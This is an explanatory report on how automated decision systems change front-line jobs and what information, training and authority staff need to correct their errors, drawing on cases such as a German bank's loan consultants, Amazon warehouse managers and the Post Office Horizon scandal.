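# When Automated Decision Systems Change Jobs: Staff Information, Training and Authority to Correct Errors

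## Automated decision systems and what a worker needs to correct one

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or produces a score or recommendation that largely settles it. Banks use such systems to approve credit, public agencies to assess benefit claims, hospitals to support diagnoses and employers to sift job applications. When an organisation introduces one, the people who used to make the decisions often move to entering data, checking outputs, handling unusual cases and explaining results. The organisation may also expect them to catch the system's mistakes. Whether they can depends a good deal on what they know about the system, what training they have had and what they are allowed to change.

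In a hypothetical case, a clerk in a benefits office opens a file in which the software has refused a claim for housing support because the applicant earns too much. The clerk checks the payslips and sees one month with a lot of overtime. The refusal looks wrong because the software seems to have treated that month's pay as normal.

The applicant gets the money only if all four of these things happen. First, the case has to reach a person. It did here, but it would not have if the software had sent the refusal letter and nobody had opened the file. Second, the clerk has to notice the error. Third, she needs a working command on the screen to change the outcome, permission to use it and the willingness to put her name to the change. Fourth, the change has to take effect, which it won't if a nightly update recalculates the claim from the same payslips and restores the refusal.

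The clerk is a reviewer, meaning an employee whom the organisation expects to check the system's outputs, whatever their job title. If she replaces the refusal with an approval, she makes an override. This is also a case correction, because it puts right one wrong decision. But the next applicant with a month of overtime will get the same refusal until somebody makes a system correction, which means changing, restricting or stopping the software so that the error does not recur. A clerk will usually need someone else to do this, but she can escalate the suspected fault by passing it to a person with more knowledge or more power to act.

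Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, people halt or change single outputs, while in systemic oversight they review aggregate data over days or weeks and recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system as a result. The framework also includes a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient's scan, and a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

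### Which systems count, and who decides

An automated decision system need not use artificial intelligence. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the country's federal rules to anything from fixed, rule-based programs to advanced AI, including software that only shows a score or summary to the officer who decides. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its September 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, also covers systems with and without AI.

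Rule-based systems and systems that learn from data pose somewhat different problems for a reviewer. The housing software may contain only a rule that compares last month's pay with a limit, and anyone with access to the rule could find the fault by reading it. A system that has learned its pattern from thousands of past claims may have no such rule to read. The reviewer then has to rely on indirect signs, such as a low confidence score or a run of odd results, and somebody has to show her those signs.

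Organisations also divide the decision between software and staff in different ways. The system may decide alone, and a person sees the case only if the applicant complains or appeals. The system's decision may take effect unless someone intervenes. For instance, each refusal may be held for two days so that a clerk can stop it. Or the system may make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person.

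A decision can be automated in effect even when the software only recommends and a person handles every case. EDPS describes the belief that such decisions are not automated as a flawed assumption about oversight. If a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the result is the same as if the system had decided alone. The paper's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool.

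Frequent agreement is by itself weak evidence that officers defer to a tool, because they would also agree often with one that was usually right. The practical advice is sounder. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding alone and set up its checks accordingly.

### What makes oversight effective

Human oversight means that people monitor a system, judge its outputs and intervene when needed. Policy documents tend to add that it must be "meaningful" or "effective", often without saying what either word means. EDPS defines both. Oversight is meaningful when it is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions", rather than a formality or symbolic gesture, and when the person can monitor the system in substance. It is effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", by preventing or reducing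 harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable.

The two definitions overlap, and other writers use the words as synonyms. Both define oversight by its results. A clerk who opens and signs every file has provided neither kind of oversight if the decisions, including the errors, are the same as they would have been without her.

A definition based on results does not specify what an employer should provide. The most useful guide to that is probably a list of conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably if and only if she meets four conditions.

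- Causal power: she can make a difference to the system or to its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither are what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards her interventions by default. The nightly update that restores the refusal turns the clerk's override into a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation. That includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
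- Self-control: she can decide on any of the courses open to her and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders off.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly, and weighs the interests of the people affected. Someone who cannot be bothered fails this condition, as does someone who overrides admissions decisions out of racism.

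On this account, effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues concede that this leaves the conditions vague. Their paper is conceptual, and they say that in some cases it will take considerable empirical research to work out which workplace factors help or hinder which condition. The account is best read as a list of places to look for a fault.

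### Where information, training and authority fit

Information belongs under epistemic access. The clerk needs the facts of the case, such as the payslips and the income figure the software used, and facts about the system, such as its tendency to misread overtime. Gaube and colleagues split noticing into three parts that can fail separately. The relevant signs have to be available, and the reviewer has to detect them and interpret them correctly. An income figure three screens away from the refusal is available in a sense, but a clerk in a hurry may never see it, or may see it and mistake it for the applicant's regular pay.

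Training mainly helps with detection and interpretation. Sterz and colleagues point to evidence that people who encounter system errors during training can become better at spotting them afterwards. In their mapping, however, training can support all four conditions, because it can also teach a reviewer how to intervene, help her recognise when her attention is slipping, and clarify what the job requires.

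Authority matches causal power less closely than it seems to. Suppose the override button works, but the clerk's manager has let it be known that anyone who uses it will have to justify doing so. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are merely unattractive, and on a strict reading the button is still a real option. The clerk has causal power but is afraid to use it. EDPS restates the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", and it treats fear of the consequences of an override as a lack of perceived agency. Gaube and colleagues list permission, skill and willingness as parts of being able to act, and then ask separately whether the intervention is feasible given its effort and cost. Under any of these schemes, an employer who permits overrides in the job description has given the clerk only part of what they need.

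Information, training and authority together still leave out time, motive and attention.

Time pressure can undo epistemic access, because a reviewer may not have time to read the facts on her screen. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Although they had relevant expertise and a sample solution, they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and the researchers chose the time limit, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

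Even a well-meaning reviewer may lack the motive to correct a system's output. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people whom the system ranks lower. Requiring a report after each override can weaken the motive to intervene, since a reviewer who doubts that she could justify the change in writing may let the output stand. Reviewers also become less attentive during long stretches of monitoring in which almost nothing goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems have competence, training, authority and support, but it barely addresses their motives.

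### Why the fault lies with the organisation

Many explanations of poor oversight begin with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it, even against contrary evidence. EDPS cites an experiment from the journal *Radiology* that shows the effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, even though they had the images in front of them.

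The benefits clerk may have a different problem. If her screen shows "income over limit" but no figure, she cannot tell a correct refusal from a wrong one, however sceptical she is. Or she may see the overtime and know what has happened, but find that only a supervisor in another building can reopen the claim. A warning about trusting computers too much would not help her then, because she has already noticed the error.

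Several of these obstacles occurred together in Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the classification, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in one of those offices could have left a wrong category in place even without automation bias.

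Other people were responsible for providing almost everything the adviser lacked in that account. Managers set workloads, arrange training and decide what staff may change, and they or the software's supplier decide what appears on the screen. Several recent works also place the fault beyond the individual worker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that formally involve a person who lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to be useful. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such setups often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns against scapegoating them. These works offer arguments and frameworks, so they do not establish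 how common the problem is.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. These conditions also imply that a clerk who could not see the income figure, or could not reopen the claim, was not responsible for the wrong refusal, even if her name is on the file.

Employers can contribute to automation bias. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and the employer generally assigns those tasks. Lack of authority may also weaken a reviewer's knowledge of the facts. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This doesn't show that they actually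 knew less. Still, a clerk who has learned that her objections change nothing has little reason to look for the income figure.

Even a well-equipped reviewer should not have to compensate for an unsafe or unreliable system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, warns against using oversight this way. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the checklist advises keeping it out of production until its developers and users have dealt with the risks.

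## How work changes when a system takes over the decision

When a system takes over a decision, employees no longer weigh the case or set terms such as the interest rate on a loan. They still enter the applicant's details and deal with the applicant, but they now also monitor the system, handle exceptions and explain its results.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this mixture comes about in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on the automatic control of industrial processes. She argued that designers automate partly because they think human operators are unreliable and inefficient. Designers then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and these tasks can add up to a job that nobody planned.

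A company installs automatic controls because they do the work better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to monitor them. If the computer works faster or weighs more factors than a person can, she cannot follow its calculations and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She must also take over when the controls fail, with skills that have faded from lack of use.

Mistakes in decisions about people can be harder to see than faults in the industrial plants Bainbridge wrote about, where a gauge shows that a tank is overheating. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, nobody at the bank finds out.

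### The loan consultants at a German bank

Two studies describe this change at a German banking group with about 135,000 employees. *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) is based on 2019 interviews with 39 loan consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the software. *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) is based on interviews and informal conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers, and on about 31 days of observation, between January 2019 and January 2025. Neither study names the bank, but the descriptions match and Mayer worked on both. The two sets of interviews probably overlap, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

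Before 2017, a consultant decided whether a customer got a loan and on what conditions. Fixed rules barred some loans, such as those to unemployed people, but she could approve a borderline case at a higher interest rate. Strich and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant, who has known him for years, sees that his account is sometimes overdrawn and that he owes money to another bank, but she approves the loan because of their relationship.

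Management blamed the bank's high default rates on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements. The bank was also losing customers to online banks that decided in days rather than weeks, and it had too few qualified consultants. In 2017 it therefore handed decisions on small private loans, up to about $100,000, to a machine-learning system. Management told consultants to enter the customer's data and click "make a decision". Within minutes the screen showed either an approval with its conditions or a rejection.

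In the renovation example, the system now rejects the application because the customer has too much debt. He may offer to pay a higher rate, but the consultant cannot accept the offer or change the outcome, and the form has no field for anything else she knows about him. Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell and profitability rose after the change. They don't say by how much, but the old process clearly made mistakes of its own.

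With each rejection, the system produced a one-page bulleted list of reasons to help the consultant explain the decision. Consultants often found the list baffling. One had no idea what "unstable financial situation" meant as the reason for turning down an applicant with an above-average income and no debts.

Many consultants dealt with this by keeping the screen turned away from the customer and giving their own reasons, based on what had commonly led to refusals in the past. If the page listed low income as the reason and the customer earned more than average, a consultant might mention a negative credit history or a new income threshold. One told the researchers that inflation or changes in the currency market made a convenient excuse for such a threshold, since the customer had no way of knowing it was untrue.

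Mayer and colleagues describe a meeting in which a consultant blamed a customer's problematic credit history. The customer was surprised and said he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry the customer did not know about. The customer was still puzzled but did not pursue the matter.

Giving a customer an invented reason for a refusal does more damage than leaving him confused. He may spend weeks looking for a credit entry that does not exist instead of challenging the real reason. His surprise may also be a sign that the system used wrong data, which a consultant busy defending a made-up explanation is likely to miss.

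The practice lasted because almost nothing discouraged it. Customers typically applied for a loan once, or a few times over several years, and assumed the consultant knew best. Those who found the explanation implausible could try another bank, and the consultant never learned why they had left.

Experienced consultants and newcomers reacted differently to the new job. The experienced ones had defined themselves by their power to decide, and one said she now felt like a "data entry assistant". The newcomers tended to welcome the system. They included former reception and front-desk staff whom the bank would previously have considered unqualified to give loan advice. Some newcomers were happy to show customers the rejection on the screen, because it ended the argument. So hiding the output was probably more common among consultants who had expertise to defend.

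Strich and colleagues warn that staff without a lending background may not know enough to question a decision, so the system's errors could go undetected. This is a reasonable inference, but neither study counted wrong decisions or tested who could spot them.

Some experienced consultants influenced decisions unofficially by changing the data. The system was strict about how long an applicant had lived in Germany but did not verify the answer, so a consultant could enter two years instead of one and perhaps get an approval. The supplier noticed and introduced software to detect such patterns. Its former chief executive said the company tolerated some of this and stepped in when it found a cluster of cases at one branch.

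Data entry, seemingly the most clerical part of the new job, had become the only place where a consultant's judgement could still affect the result. Altering the data was a poor way to correct errors because it left a false record with no reason for the change, and it worked as well for a customer the consultant liked as for one the system had misjudged.

By 2025, senior management saw the situation as a growing problem. The bank's business model depended on branches and personal advice, but its consultants now added little to the decision or the explanation. One manager worried that customers would see no reason to choose the bank over a digital one. Mayer and colleagues report this commercial concern but do not describe any plan to let consultants correct a decision.

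### Where the power to decide goes

The consultants lost their discretion, but a handful of other people at the supplier, who met no applicants, gained some. After many refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, the system's analysis of repayments indicated that recent arrivals were more likely to default. The system added length of stay as a criterion, which the supplier's management board had to approve, and applicants who had lived in the country for less than six months could no longer get a loan. Previously, thousands of consultants would have decided case by case whether a recent arrival should get one.

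Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described the same shift in government in "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002). Their main examples were student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. In the older arrangement, which they call street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and has some freedom in applying the rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through software that structures the questions and much of the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software processes routine cases from beginning to end. The remaining staff build and run it, manage the organisation, or deal with citizens who have questions and objections.

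In the third arrangement, the people who turn legislation into software hold most of the discretion. A law may refer to a student who lives away from home, and a designer has to decide what counts as away and which database to use as proof. Bovens and Zouridis worried that such choices work almost like legislation but are not subject to the usual checks on lawmakers.

The bank went through roughly the same stages. The supplier's earlier tool recommended a decision that consultants could change or ignore, and the 2017 version removed that choice. Unlike the Dutch systems, which applied rules that people had written, the bank's system derived lending criteria from data. Even so, the board's approval shows that somebody chose the length-of-stay rule.

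### Why responsibility stays with the employee

Authority over a decision can move to a supplier or a central office while front-line staff still have to answer for the result. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry" in *From Tool to Agent*. They use "authority" to mean issuing the decision that counts, and "accountability" to mean having to justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences. They interviewed 16 workers in the United States, five of whom worked in finance with software that approved or denied loans.

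The simplest reason for the asymmetry is that the customer is sitting opposite a person. One banker pointed out that customers cannot ask the system why it denied them, so they ask her. A loan officer recalled that he could only apologize when two friends in very similar situations received opposite decisions. Workers like these wanted to know why an application was denied and what the customer could change before reapplying, but the software often showed them neither.

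Organisations also tend not to decide who should answer for a wrong denial. Lee and colleagues observe that employers brought in the systems in the study for productivity, efficiency or coordination, and that the worker's role often emerged only afterwards. Without a decision, the duty falls by default on whoever had it before. At the German bank, management actively kept it there by instructing consultants to communicate the software's decisions.

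Employees may have their own reasons for holding on to responsibility. The German consultants feared that if they admitted they only typed in the numbers, customers would do it themselves online and the bank would question why it needed consultants. They protected their standing by presenting the decision as a product of their expertise, but they also took responsibility for refusals that they could neither explain nor reverse.

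Responsibility can instead weaken for everyone involved. *The computer says no* (Koeszegi, Zafari and Grabler, 2024) argues that handing decisions to automated systems may diffuse accountability, encourage too much trust in the system and reduce workers' sense that they can act effectively. The former front-desk staff who pointed to the screen when a customer objected fit that description quite well. For the customer, the result is much the same as an invented explanation, because he still has nobody to persuade.

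Having a duty to explain a decision is different from being to blame for it. An employer can reasonably ask a consultant to explain a refusal she did not make, provided she has the real reasons. Blaming her for a wrong refusal she could not have prevented is harder to justify. Customers are unlikely to make this distinction, and managers who look only at complaints may not either.

The problem is most obvious in unusual cases. Two branch managers in the American interviews described bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. In their experience, these bankruptcies were weaker evidence about the applicant than the system's decision implied. The software gave them few ways to record the circumstances or change the result, so they could do little more than recognise an exception, even though handling exceptions is supposed to be one of the new human tasks.

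Using software does not always change work in this way. The six physicians in the same study kept the final decision and used the system's suggestions to check or extend their own reasoning. Each group had only five or six people, so the interviews cannot show how common either arrangement is. They do show that what workers need depends heavily on where the employer chooses to put the system in the chain of decisions.

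### Seed sorters and recruiters

Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with two other employers whose staff also had to explain decisions they could not easily overrule. The first was a biotechnology company that develops new plant varieties. Its seed sorters used to judge quality by eye and by hand, choose among about 150 sorting parameters such as colour and shape, and advise supply chain managers on where to send each batch. The company then introduced machines that took images of every seed, including x-rays, and sorted it before the sorters could object. The sorters now loaded the machines, switched them on and cleaned the floor.

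At first the sorters behaved like the loan consultants. When a manager asked why a batch had done badly, a sorter would mention colour or size, even if the model had used something else. But the managers needed specific information to decide where the seed should go, and unlike bank customers, they came back. One complained in a team meeting that "colour" was not enough to plan with.

Over time the sorters taught themselves to read the machine's images. They noticed recurring features, discussed them with colleagues, and began to connect them with how the seed grew. For example, uneven levels of chlorophyll could mean that some plants would come up late. Chance conversations with managers turned into weekly meetings, and the sorters ran small studies comparing image features with results in the field. Managers came to rely on the sorters' explanations, including when the company had to decide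 whether to refund a buyer who had complained.

The second employer was a consumer goods company with more than 200,000 employees. In 2018 it introduced a system that scored job applicants by comparing their personality traits with patterns in employee performance. Recruiters could no longer see CVs or motivation letters, and they clicked a button to reject everyone below a threshold. They minded less than the consultants or the sorters did. Senior managers had long dismissed their opinions of candidates, so recruiters put the scores and graphs in their presentations because these looked more objective.

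The managers soon had questions about the scores. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad and, when told it was low, asked why. Starting in late 2019, recruiters and the system's developers spent four months working on a new report. It compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees, explained the scores in words, and suggested interview questions about weak traits. Managers used the new report more readily, and one argued for hiring a candidate partly because she had the highest score.

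Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference between the three groups to whether clients valued the employees' expertise and whether repeated contact let employees learn what clients needed. This explanation fits all three cases, but three cases are too few to easily rule out others. The seed sorters also had an advantage that did not depend on conversation, because they could watch the seeds go by and later find out how the seeds had performed. One sorter said that he sometimes disagreed with the machine and then heard from buyers that the seed was good. A loan consultant gets no such feedback about an applicant whom the system rejected.

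Better explanations also do not necessarily improve error detection. The seed sorters learned something about the model that could help them recognise a fault, and they took on the job of validating it when buyers complained. The recruiters made the scores easier to understand and more persuasive. Mayer and colleagues report no test of whether the scores identified good employees. If they did not, the improved report would have made people more likely to trust misleading scores.

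### Supervisors and software engineers

Supervisors have a similar problem with their staff, because a central system sets the schedule, forecast or productivity target that the supervisors have to meet. Researchers have recently begun to study this outside gig-economy platforms. *Lost in Automation?* (2025) examines it through 51 interviews with middle managers and shop-floor workers at three Spanish dark stores, shops closed to the public that only fulfil online orders. Lee and colleagues also point to research on frontline supervisors who answer for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest.

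*The Algorithm's Middlemen* draws on interviews with 26 managers at Amazon's warehouses in Poland, 14 in 2018–2019 and 12 in 2023–2025. They ranged from entry-level area managers to managers in charge of whole shifts and departments. Almost all privately doubted the company's forecasts. One said that several systems for predicting deliveries disagreed with each other and that he might as well use a crystal ball. Another put the error rate at 40 or 50%.

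Some of these managers kept their own spreadsheets and quietly rearranged leave or overtime based on them. They also softened the targets for their staff. A manager might ask what had gone wrong with the equipment instead of reading out a number, or accept a broken computer as a reason to disregard a bad report.

Raising the problem openly was riskier. One manager was reprimanded for asking two or three questions at a meeting because his questions supposedly showed his warehouse in a bad light. Another had learned to keep quiet. Managers who secretly compensate for a bad forecast keep the warehouse running, but head office then sees a plan that appears to have worked and has less reason to repair the system.

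The interviews show clearly how such workarounds operate but are weak evidence of how widespread they are. The researchers found participants through informal networks and acknowledge that unhappy managers may be over-represented, and the figure of 40 or 50% is one person's estimate.

Software engineers have kept more of their authority. Many now review code written by an AI model instead of writing it themselves. The AI developer Anthropic reports in "When AI builds itself" (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own count of how much it uses its own product, so the share may well be far above the norm elsewhere.

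An engineer who writes a payment function has to decide what happens if the connection drops halfway through. If she reviews the function instead, that decision has already been made, perhaps without a comment to mark it, and she has to work out whether it was right. If it was wrong, she can reject or rewrite the code, which is much more than a loan consultant can do. Her difficulty is more likely to be understanding the code well enough and finding the time to do so.

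### The loan consultant's tasks before and after

The table compares the consultant's work before and after the 2017 change, using the accounts by Strich and colleagues and Mayer and colleagues.

| Task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Running the meeting | The consultant chooses the structure and the questions | The software sets the fields and their order |
| Gathering information | The consultant asks for documents and reads them; another department verifies them | The consultant enters the customer's data; the software adds account and credit records |
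| Weighing the case | The consultant uses the documents, past experience and her knowledge of the customer | The software does this alone |
| Setting the amount and interest rate | The consultant decides | The software decides |
| Handling an exception | The consultant can approve a borderline case, for instance at a higher rate | The consultant has no official route; some alter the data |
| Explaining a refusal | The consultant gives the reasons for her own decision | The consultant receives a one-page list of reasons, and shows it, hides it or substitutes her own |
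| Correcting a wrong decision | The consultant can reconsider | The consultant cannot change the result |
| Offering other products | The consultant looks for suitable ones if she has time | The software suggests them, and the consultant has more time to sell them |
| Finding customers who need a loan | The consultant waits for them to ask | The software flags customers who apply elsewhere, and the consultant calls them |

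## Information: what staff can see about a decision and the system

A reviewer can draw on facts about the case, the output and the system. The benefits clerk from the opening example needs some of each.

Facts about the case include the applicant's payslips, his tenancy agreement and any sign that a document is missing. They let the clerk judge whether he qualifies, without relying on the software.

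Facts about the output concern this one refusal and include the income figure the software used, the reasons for the result and, if the software calculates one, a confidence score. She can use these to find the step that went wrong. If the software used a monthly income of £2,900 and the payslips show £2,200 in every month but one, she has probably found it.

Facts about the system, such as its purpose, error rate, known faults and recent changes, apply to all the cases it handles. They mostly help staff decide where to look for errors. A clerk with 60 refusals to check before lunch cannot study every payslip, but if she knows that the software misreads overtime, she can start with the files that include overtime.

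Staff need information about both the individual decision and the system. With only the case records, the clerk would have to redo every decision by hand, which is the work the software was supposed to save. If she knows about the overtime fault but cannot open the payslips, she may suspect an error but cannot confirm it.

### How information gets lost

Sometimes the screen shows only a score because the employer has nothing else to show. Many lenders, for example, buy credit scores from outside companies. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a score is opaque, it is hard for the lender to tell whether the score is wrong, and therefore hard to correct it.

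In an Austrian case, a mobile phone provider turned a customer down because of a negative score from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but the agency cited trade secrets when she asked how it had produced the original one. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that trade secrecy is not an absolute defence against such a request. The ruling helps the customer more than it helps an employee of the phone company, who presumably also had only the score to go on.

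Reasons are of little use if staff cannot follow them, as the German loan consultants found with their one-page lists.

Records also lose detail when software combines or condenses them. If it averages six payslips, a month of overtime no longer shows. Written summaries can also omit details. According to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), the UK's Home Office intended to start using an Asylum Case Summarisation tool in January 2026. If such a summary left out an arrest the applicant had described, a caseworker who read only the summary would have no reason to think anything was missing.

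Organisations may also withhold details of systems they run themselves. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

An unannounced change can make a reviewer's knowledge out of date. If the software supplier fixes the overtime fault but introduces one in holiday pay, the clerk will keep checking overtime. Aviation provides a clear example of the danger. Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, had a new system called MCAS that adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding MCAS to limited transparency and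 inadequate training.

### Cases that never reach a person

Better information on the screen does not help if no one opens the file. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, 2021) examines how Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to decisions that pass through several stages, some automated and some not. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The paper identifies five complications, two of which are mainly legal questions: which stage counts as the decision, and whether an effect must occur, or only be possible, for the decision to count as significant.

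The other three relate to what staff can see. Human input may be adequate overall but missing for some people, for instance if clerks read every claim except those the software refuses for a missing document. An early automated stage can also rule out a result before a person gets involved. A recruiter who carefully reads every shortlisted application still cannot hire someone the filter removed. Finally, focusing on the last step can distract from the importance of earlier stages. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt calls this perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to the person who decides last.

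An early stage can matter even when it rejects nobody. Public Law Project's *Explaining algorithms and automation* (2019) notes that it may determine which staff assess a case, and so the type and quality of the review. According to *When is a decision automated?*, the Home Office defended a tool that sorted visa applications as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In August 2020 the department pledged to stop using the tool, and the tool's full details remain unknown. An officer could have read every application she received without learning why it had gone to her rather than to a colleague.

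Staff may also never see an unusual case because the system does not detect that it is unusual. EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which offered advice to patients of a National Health Service general practice. In 2018 the healthcare regulator raised concerns about the checker's safety, including instances where it had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A doctor can do little about bad advice from the software that a patient has followed at home.

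Staff who see only the cases that the system passes to them will judge it by those cases. The practical remedy is to also give them a random sample of the cases it settled or filtered out.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In the UK Post Office's Horizon scandal, people had to answer for a system's output without knowing its faults. Horizon was accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, that recorded transactions in post office branches and calculated how much money each branch should have. It did not approve or refuse anything, but when its figure was higher than the cash in the branch, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss, and often as proof of theft or false accounting.

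Subpostmasters ran many branches under contract and were not Post Office employees. They depended on the Post Office for information about the software, and it expected them to cover the losses that the software showed.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), found in the first volume of its report that Fujitsu employees knew the original version of Horizon could produce losses or gains that were "illusory rather than real". He was also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". A new version replaced the original in 2010, and some employees knew that it had defects too, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

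A subpostmaster with a shortfall could recount the cash and check the receipts. But if a fault in the Horizon software had created the shortfall, there was no missing money to find, so she needed to know that Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist.

Many subpostmasters have said that when they rang the helpline, staff told them nobody else was having trouble. An adviser who had never heard of the defects could have said this in good faith, and callers had no way to tell whether an adviser was uninformed or hiding the defects.

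The answer was damaging either way, because comparison with other branches was one of the few checks that might have exposed the fault. A subpostmaster who believed she was the only one had no reason to look for other cases, and a single unexplained shortfall looks like carelessness or dishonesty. Fifty shortfalls after the same type of transaction would look like a software problem.

About 1,000 people were prosecuted, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. The Post Office also wrongly suspended thousands of subpostmasters or ended their contracts. Sir Wyn found a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides. By 30 September 2026, Horizon compensation had reached about £1.73 billion for more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and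 Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

The inquiry has yet to publish its conclusions on who was to blame. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the police are focusing on 15 suspects and are waiting for those conclusions before setting out a timetable for their own investigation.

Whatever the inquiry concludes about motives, an organisation that uses a system's figures as proof has an incentive to keep quiet about faults, because an accused person can use each admitted fault to challenge the figures. So the people who rely on the figures to recover debts or bring prosecutions should not be the ones who decide whether to tell staff and contractors about a fault.

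### Whether explanations help

Software suppliers and regulators often propose using explanations to reveal a system's errors. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as a particular applicant's credit score. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across many cases. Bauer and colleagues argue that a local explanation can help a reviewer judge whether the reasons for a score are plausible, and therefore whether to overrule it. They also give a well-known example in which an explanation showed that a model meant to distinguish wolves from dogs was relying on snow in the background of the pictures.

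EDPS is more doubtful about explanations, arguing that they typically clarify routine decisions and may not reveal a model's limits in unusual cases, where a reviewer is most needed. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model look sound.

An older experiment supports this concern. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Some histories came with a correct or incorrect recommendation from a machine-learning system and one of several forms of explanation. EDPS reports that the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easy-to-understand explanation.

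The reported drop occurred with incorrect recommendations and a particular kind of explanation, so the experiment does not show that explanations are harmful in general. The clinicians were also reading about hypothetical patients whom they could not question. The study predates systems that can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. Those justifications may mislead clinicians more or less than the explanations in the study did, and an employer should test this before relying on them.

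The most important part of an explanation is probably a detail that the reviewer can check against a source outside the system. "Income over limit: £2,900, from the March payslip" is only slightly longer than the "income over limit" on the benefits clerk's screen, but with it she would know which document to open.

EDPS recommends confidence scores, but it also warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities. Software that treats overtime as regular pay may give the resulting refusal as high a confidence score as a correct one.

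### A three-month study of reviewers' screens

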